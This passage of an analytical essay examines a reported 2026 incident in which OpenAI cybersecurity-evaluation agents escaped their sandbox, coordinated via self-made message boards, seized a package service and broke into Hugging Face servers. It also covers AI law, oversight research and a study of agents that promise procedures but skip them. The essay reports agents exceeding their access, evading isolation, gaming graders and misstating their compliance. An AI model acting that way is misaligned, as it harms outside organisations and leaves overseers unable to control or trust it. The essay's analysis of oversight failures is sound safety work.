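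Continuing probably seemed reasonable because a hacking test is bound to trigger security alerts. The sweep was inside the research network, and stopping would have interrupted the test. OpenAI's report gives no indication that the responders knew what the other team had seen in May, or that agents had gained administrator rights over the package service the day before. There is also no sign that they knew an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister made that public only in September.

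Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* presents the May observation and the June alert together, which makes them look damning, but the staff on call probably saw only one of them. A fair judgement would also require knowing how many similar alerts they had rightly dismissed, which OpenAI has not said.

Even given what the responders knew, though, letting the run continue was a poor decision. They had found that agents were in contact with each other and moving through the network, which was enough to show that the isolation had failed, whether or not they could foresee an attack on another company. Continuing for a few hours while someone senior looked at it would have been defensible, but the run went on for another week, and the news did not reach the leaders who needed it.

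### The restart of 7 July

The agents' activity overloaded the package service, which failed late on 4 July. The next day responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they knew about and started a rebuilt service. On 6 July they reported the flaw to the software's developer, and on 7 July the cybersecurity evaluations resumed.

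The repair was quick and competent. It also closely resembles the "find and fix" method that Hollnagel attributes to Safety-I, because staff located a broken component, mended it and assumed that the environment matched the plan again. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, but the agents were still inclined to look for another, and by 8 July they had made one and were back on the internet. The restart is harder to defend than the decision of 27 June, because by the time of the restart staff had proof that agents had seized part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood even the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security issue, and only afterwards as a result of how the models pursued hard tasks.

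### Hugging Face finds the intruder

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, by METR and Redwood's count. Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion with the help of software that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and stopped it without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system and said the company did not know which model was running it.

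Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 logged events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The safeguards' designers had expected attackers to submit such code, but here the victim submitted it. Hugging Face did the analysis with an openly available model on its own machines instead.

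On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, which responders again traced to ExploitGym. This time they began stopping the runs within six hours. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same incident.

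The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from the same kind of monitoring and led to the same evaluation, and staff did not know of any link to Hugging Face on either day. The evidence was more serious in July, when agents were taking over a research cluster. But staff stopped the test in July on internal evidence alone, so they probably had the means to stop it in June too.

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part on 21 July in a statement it called preliminary. The statement described the tests as running in "a highly isolated environment" and credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity. It left out the observation in May, the alert in June and the compromised package service in July. Its writers may not have known about all of these, but they described the environment as it was planned. OpenAI staff described the earlier activity at a security conference on 5 August, and the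 report disclosed the missed signals three weeks later. Forlini points out that OpenAI has still not published the prompt it gave the agents.

Experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have reached a risk category for which OpenAI's safety policy required a pause in development. OpenAI said on 28 July that it would consider the matter under that policy once its review was complete. By then it had stopped all work with the main model, so it stopped before making the formal assessment that the policy relies on.

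### What OpenAI says it changed

Most of the changes OpenAI describes in its two August accounts are barriers and rules. Fewer are ways for managers to learn more about how testing is done day to day.

| Change | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Stronger sandboxes and tighter limits on network access | Barriers |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | A rule, and knowledge of what agents do |
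| For the most severe alerts, a pause unless responders can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | A rule |
| Set triggers for escalation, named teams, and clear authority to stop and restart runs | Rules |
| Regular automated attacks on OpenAI's own test environments | Knowledge of whether the environment matches the plan |
| A review of the working practices that shaped detection and response | Knowledge of what staff do (still under way in August) |

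The 30-minute rule is the best answer to what happened on 27 June. That alert was genuine, but staff judged the activity behind it acceptable. Under the new rule, their judgement would not have been enough if someone had classed the alert as severe. The rule also assumes very little about what a future incident will look like. But if most alerts prove harmless, people who want to finish a test may become quick to declare a false alarm. Only the last item in the table would show whether that was happening, and OpenAI has published no findings from it.

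OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, which makes the incident a favorable test. Warnings had also reached people in May and June without stopping anything. A METR review in October found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI has since widened that coverage.

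### Incidents as the law imagines them

SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. KQED reports that the reporting requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

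The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exclusion belongs to that clause and applies to evaluations designed to elicit such deception. ExploitGym is designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion may not apply to it. OpenAI could still argue that it had nothing to report. It says the agents tried to fool the automated graders, but that it found little evidence they tried to thwart human reviewers.

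California's legislature pictured a grave incident as people getting hurt or a model acting against its developer. A break-in at another company during a test, with nobody injured, fits neither description well. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that on 21 August OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models in training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, welcomed the request. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider was less charitable, writing that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. The legislative session was nearly over, and it was unclear whether the change could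 pass in time.

The proposed definition closely fits the July intrusion. It fits the 27 June alert much less well, because responders had then seen activity only on OpenAI's own network. Under a law that used this definition, an incident could go unreported at the stage when a warning would be most useful.

The EU's AI Act is similarly hard to apply to the incident. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure them and report serious incidents, but only once a model is placed on the market. The Next Web notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the model that did most of the hacking never went on sale. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers argue this exemption puts OpenAI's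 evaluations outside the Act.

The Act's text seems to support their view for the main model. The case is less clear for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and was a commercial product by late July. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for trials that a company deliberately sets up outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned one, although the agents did reach real systems.

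The Commission has not accepted that the matter is outside its powers. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Anthropic's case concerns a model that gained access to three outside organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month, but that the decision might slip into January (Faisal, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Two days later the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual turnover.

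### Woods on AI agents

David Woods, a founder of resilience engineering, warned about AI agents seven months before the incident, in his December 2025 slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*. Their argument is related to the idea of work as imagined, though they do not use the term. Woods starts from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which act correctly according to their model of the world but cannot detect whether that model matches the world they are in. People give machines more authority as the machines become more capable, so the same mistake does more damage. Woods adds that developers overestimate how competent their systems are and underestimate how often the real world will surprise them.

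The incident fits only part of this. OpenAI's error was to *underestimate* its agents, at least as hackers. Not all the agents were literal-minded in Wiener's sense, either. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" before the attack went ahead, and a few others refused to join in. Woods worries about agents that fail to coordinate, but these coordinated well enough to divide up the work, while the people in charge of them failed to pass on what one team had seen in May.

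Woods is more useful on what people monitoring a system can tell from the cues they get. He cites a 2025 study by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, which found that the cues available to crews could be too ambiguous to show that automation was misbehaving, and that too many alerts could hide the important ones. A port sweep during a hacking test is also a very ambiguous cue. Woods recommends testing how well people and software agents work together when plans are disrupted. OpenAI says it tested its sandbox before the incident, but in its two August accounts it does not mention rehearsing what staff would do if the sandbox failed.

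## Daily practice where AI is built and used

The Hugging Face incident shows how staff at one company worked over a few weeks. A much larger body of research covers how people in industry carry out "responsible AI", meaning work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI products. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 such studies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Applying Hollnagel's terms to their findings, and to the other research below, is again an outside interpretation. But their advice to regulators is close to his. They expect rules to work best when legislators design them around how the work "is actually performed".

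### What 161 studies found

The review finds progress. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never thought of fairness as relevant to their jobs, and some who found biases found them "by happenstance". From 2023 on, more companies had specialist staff, internal audits and established procedures for fairness testing. Some began to count good documentation towards employees' performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

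Training is still poor, and more than 120 of the papers report that even people assigned to this work often lack the expertise for it. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. In another, practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting the data on people's sex, which often fails because other data reveal it.

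A similar number of papers say that companies give responsible AI less priority than building and launching products. Testers have to fit their work into schedules that product teams set, so they often do only superficial checks, and managers push back when the work would delay a launch. More than 100 papers describe the available guidelines and tools as too abstract. In a 2024 survey of over 1,000 executives, companies were struggling to use guidelines from big technology firms, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to the stages of development. People who write such guidelines are in Hollnagel's allocentric position, since they have to imagine work that others will do. Nineteen of the studies proposed tools for particular uses or stages of development, and in many of these, researchers designed the tools with practitioners, much as Shorrock recommends for procedures.

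Most of this evidence is work as disclosed, meaning what people say about their work. Interviews were used in 106 papers, surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. Only three papers reported contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and two reported controlled experiments. The review also includes some ethnographic and field studies but does not count them separately, so the number of papers based on observation is somewhat higher than three, though clearly small.

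This weakens the evidence of progress more than the evidence of barriers. People who say their company takes fairness seriously have an interest in saying so, and may only have learned the expected vocabulary. Blaming management is convenient too, but complaints about deadlines and missing support appear in so many studies that they are hard to dismiss. Researchers discovered the misuse of toolkits mainly by watching people try to use them, because practitioners who misunderstand a metric can't report the mistake in an interview.

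The review also contains little about the companies whose safety policies and incidents have received the most attention. Most of the studies it covers are about older, predictive systems, and Deng and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the developers that researchers still need to study.

### The dispute over the principle-practice gap

Researchers usually describe the problem as a gap between principles and practice. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) offered five explanations for the gap, from a divide between disciplines to an overabundance of tools, and proposed a broad, participatory form of impact assessment to close it. Others object to this framing. In *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, Herzog and Blank criticise calls to bridge the gap with clear rules or hired ethics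 experts when the purpose is to speed up adoption or win trust. They think such efforts tend to turn ethics into one more technical requirement.

Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, did fieldwork with three startups that were working on both their principles and their practices. People there developed the two together, in no fixed order, and their values changed with time and circumstances. This differs from the idea of a gap to be bridged, which implies that principles and practices are separate, that work proceeds from one to the other, and that neither changes. Their account is believable for a young organisation deciding what it stands for, but it fits a law or a published safety framework much less well, because outsiders need to know whether a company followed the text in force on a given day.

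For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. They chose a field where people broadly share a social purpose, so that commercial incentives alone could not explain differences between practitioners. By their account, practitioners draw on their profession, their employer's purpose and the data they have to work out what a principle requires, rather than simply applying it.

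Privacy, for example, meant different things to two participants. One participant's organisation built a chatbot for people who might be suffering exploitation. It assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, collects no IP addresses and includes a quick-exit button. Another participant, who investigates trafficking with dark-web data, took privacy to mean keeping that data secure, and was otherwise willing to use whatever might expose exploitation. Both could say they respected privacy, and a written principle that only named it would not settle which of them was right.

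Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points at which a concern can disappear:

| Point | How the concern is lost | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | People don't recognise it as a problem | Asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, an investigator had little to say |
| Judgement | Other priorities outweigh it | A participant working on supply-chain risk software said that revenue had to come first |
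| Action | People lack the means to act, or pass responsibility on | A researcher wanted to work alongside a tool's intended users but had no resources for it |
| Building | The concern shapes the design only partly, or the result doesn't last | Some tools fell out of use after staff left |

This divides the gap into kinds more than it refutes it. The researcher without resources knew what ought to happen but could not do it, which is a gap in the ordinary sense. The division is useful because each kind of loss needs a different remedy. Ethics training may help an investigator who has not thought about profiling, but it does nothing for someone who lacks money or authority. Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on what participants told them and did not observe the work, so the concerns they are most likely to have missed are those that nobody in the field perceives.

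### Symbolic compliance

An organisation can follow its rules exactly without becoming any safer. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They warn about symbolic compliance, in which a firm adopts the appearance of safety without changing its core practices. Staff may fill in every form and hold every review meeting, so someone comparing work as prescribed with work as done would find no mismatch, even though the risk had not changed.

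Deng and colleagues point to a precedent in American employment law. After the United States banned discrimination at work, firms set up personnel procedures that courts treated as evidence of diligence, even where their underlying practices had not changed. A vague law encourages this because a visible procedure is the easiest thing to show a judge.

A good way to tell a real safeguard from a symbolic one is to ask whether a bad result can stop anything. Kroll and colleagues question the use of a safety test if leaders routinely release products that fail it. They contrast this with site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large online services running. Leaders agree in advance how much failure they will accept, and they can delay new features once a service exceeds that limit. Executives can often override the limit, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a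 written review afterwards. The arrangement works partly because outages cost the company money. Where safety conflicts with a firm's commercial interests, Kroll and colleagues think the pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulators.

Kroll and colleagues base their argument on past disasters and earlier research, and they did not measure how common symbolic compliance is at AI companies. Deng and colleagues say only that it may already be emerging there.

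### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and border control, but this oversight could easily become a formality. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that an overseer can understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

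These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Most organisations therefore probably have at least another year to prepare.

Research on automation suggests that human overseers are often unreliable. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that both experts and novices monitor automated systems poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. People also show automation bias, which means that they follow wrong advice from decision aids and miss problems the aids fail to flag. The review found that neither training nor instructions prevent this bias. Kroll and colleagues add that people generally make poor backups for machines,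 because someone who is not actively in control grows complacent and loses track of the situation.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues describe the driver as a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails.

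Article 14 says that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy if training and instructions don't work. Article 26's requirement that overseers have authority and support is more promising, because an overseer who has two minutes per case and must justify every override will rarely override anything.

A checklist can't easily show whether human oversight works. An inspector can confirm that an organisation has named an overseer, that the overseer has a training certificate and that the stop button stops the system, but not whether the overseer would catch a mistake. Records of overrides aren't enough to tell either. If a system is wrong in one case in a hundred, someone who approves everything is right 99% of the time. A record with almost no overrides could therefore come from a careful person overseeing a good system or from someone who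 has stopped checking.

A better test would hide known errors among real cases and count how many the overseer caught. It would cost far more than a checklist, the result would hold only for that workload and version of the system, and people who knew about the test would probably pay more attention than usual. Do-Ngoc and Carmel would start oversight earlier, with a record of developers' assumptions and the alternatives they rejected. This would give reviewers more to question, though the record could also become the kind of paperwork that Kroll and colleagues warn about.

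### AI agents' promises and their logs

An AI agent's overseer can have a log of every action the agent took with its software tools, a record that researchers who interview people lack. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) compared such logs with models' statements about what they would do. This is close to comparing work as disclosed with work as done, although Hollnagel and Shorrock meant those terms for people. Shin traces the comparison to Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who argued in 1974 that professionals state one theory of how they act and follow another.

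Shin ran 2,031 sessions. In the main experiment, the models had 50 files to check and a tool that could process them in a batch. Shin measured compliance as the share of files the models opened individually. With the default wording, compliance was 0% for all six models in all 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions but never followed it.

The 0% depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Shin summarises the default prompt as "check these files". When the prompt explicitly forbade batch reading, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100%, while GPT-4o stayed at 0%. In a separate experiment, one mid-session correction fixed the problem in all 30 default sessions.

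Compliance also varied by task, averaging 97% when models had to keep an audit trail of reasons for each decision but only 4% when they had to find and mask personal data before analysing it. Shin attributes this gap to training that rewards detailed written reasons but not carrying out steps in a set order. This fits the results, though Shin inferred what the training rewarded and did not measure it.

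When Shin removed the batch tools from the file-reading task, average compliance across three models rose from 0% to about 75%. Two reached 100%, but Llama 3.3 70B reached only 24%. Without a batch tool, opening files one at a time was almost the only way to do the job, so the experiment shows that removing a shortcut can raise compliance, not that the models became more inclined to follow instructions.

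Shin offers two theorems to explain why the gap arises and why it is hard to see. The first is about models trained on ratings of their text. It assumes that the reward depends only on the text, that the user cares about the model's behaviour, and that the same text can accompany different behaviour. Under these assumptions, for any model that earns the highest possible reward, another earns the same reward and serves the user better. The reward is the same for both, so it does nothing to prevent a gap.

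Shin makes the stronger claim that a gap is inevitable on average. That requires assuming that training tends to produce models that promise and then take the shortcut, because a model that keeps its promises can also earn the highest reward. Shin builds this assumption into the theorem's wording without deriving it. The theorem also doesn't cover training that checks behaviour, and developers now commonly train agents partly on whether they complete tasks.

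According to the second theorem, nobody can detect the gap from text alone. The remainder, *D* = *b* − E[*b* | *y*], is the behaviour *b* minus the best prediction of it from the text *y*. By the data processing inequality in information theory, processing a message can't add information to it. So if *D* is statistically independent of *y*, no judgement based only on the text can contain information about *D*.

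The result depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. If compliance is either yes or no, *D* is independent of the text only when the text gives no information about compliance or determines it completely. The theorem was supposed to prove the first possibility.

Shin's tests suggest that the text reveals a little. AI judges that saw only the text classified 40–53% of sessions correctly on average, against about 33% for random guessing among three categories. Nine human raters did much worse, and by majority vote recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Random guessing should have found some of them, so the raters were probably biased towards the other answers as well as short of information. Scoring from the logs was at least 95% accurate, so Shin's advice to collect and check logs is sound even without the theorem. A person or a program still has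 to read the logs, and OpenAI was not running its automated monitors on the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

The six models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind those in use in December 2026, so Shin's percentages may not hold for current agents. Shin has published the tasks and scoring method, so others can repeat the comparison on newer models. Shin also forecasts that a gap will appear, on average, in any assistant that is trained on human ratings and has a tool for taking shortcuts, if neither its training nor its evaluation covers behaviour. Agents whose training rewards completed tasks arguably fall outside that forecast, so a small gap in the newest models would not refute it.
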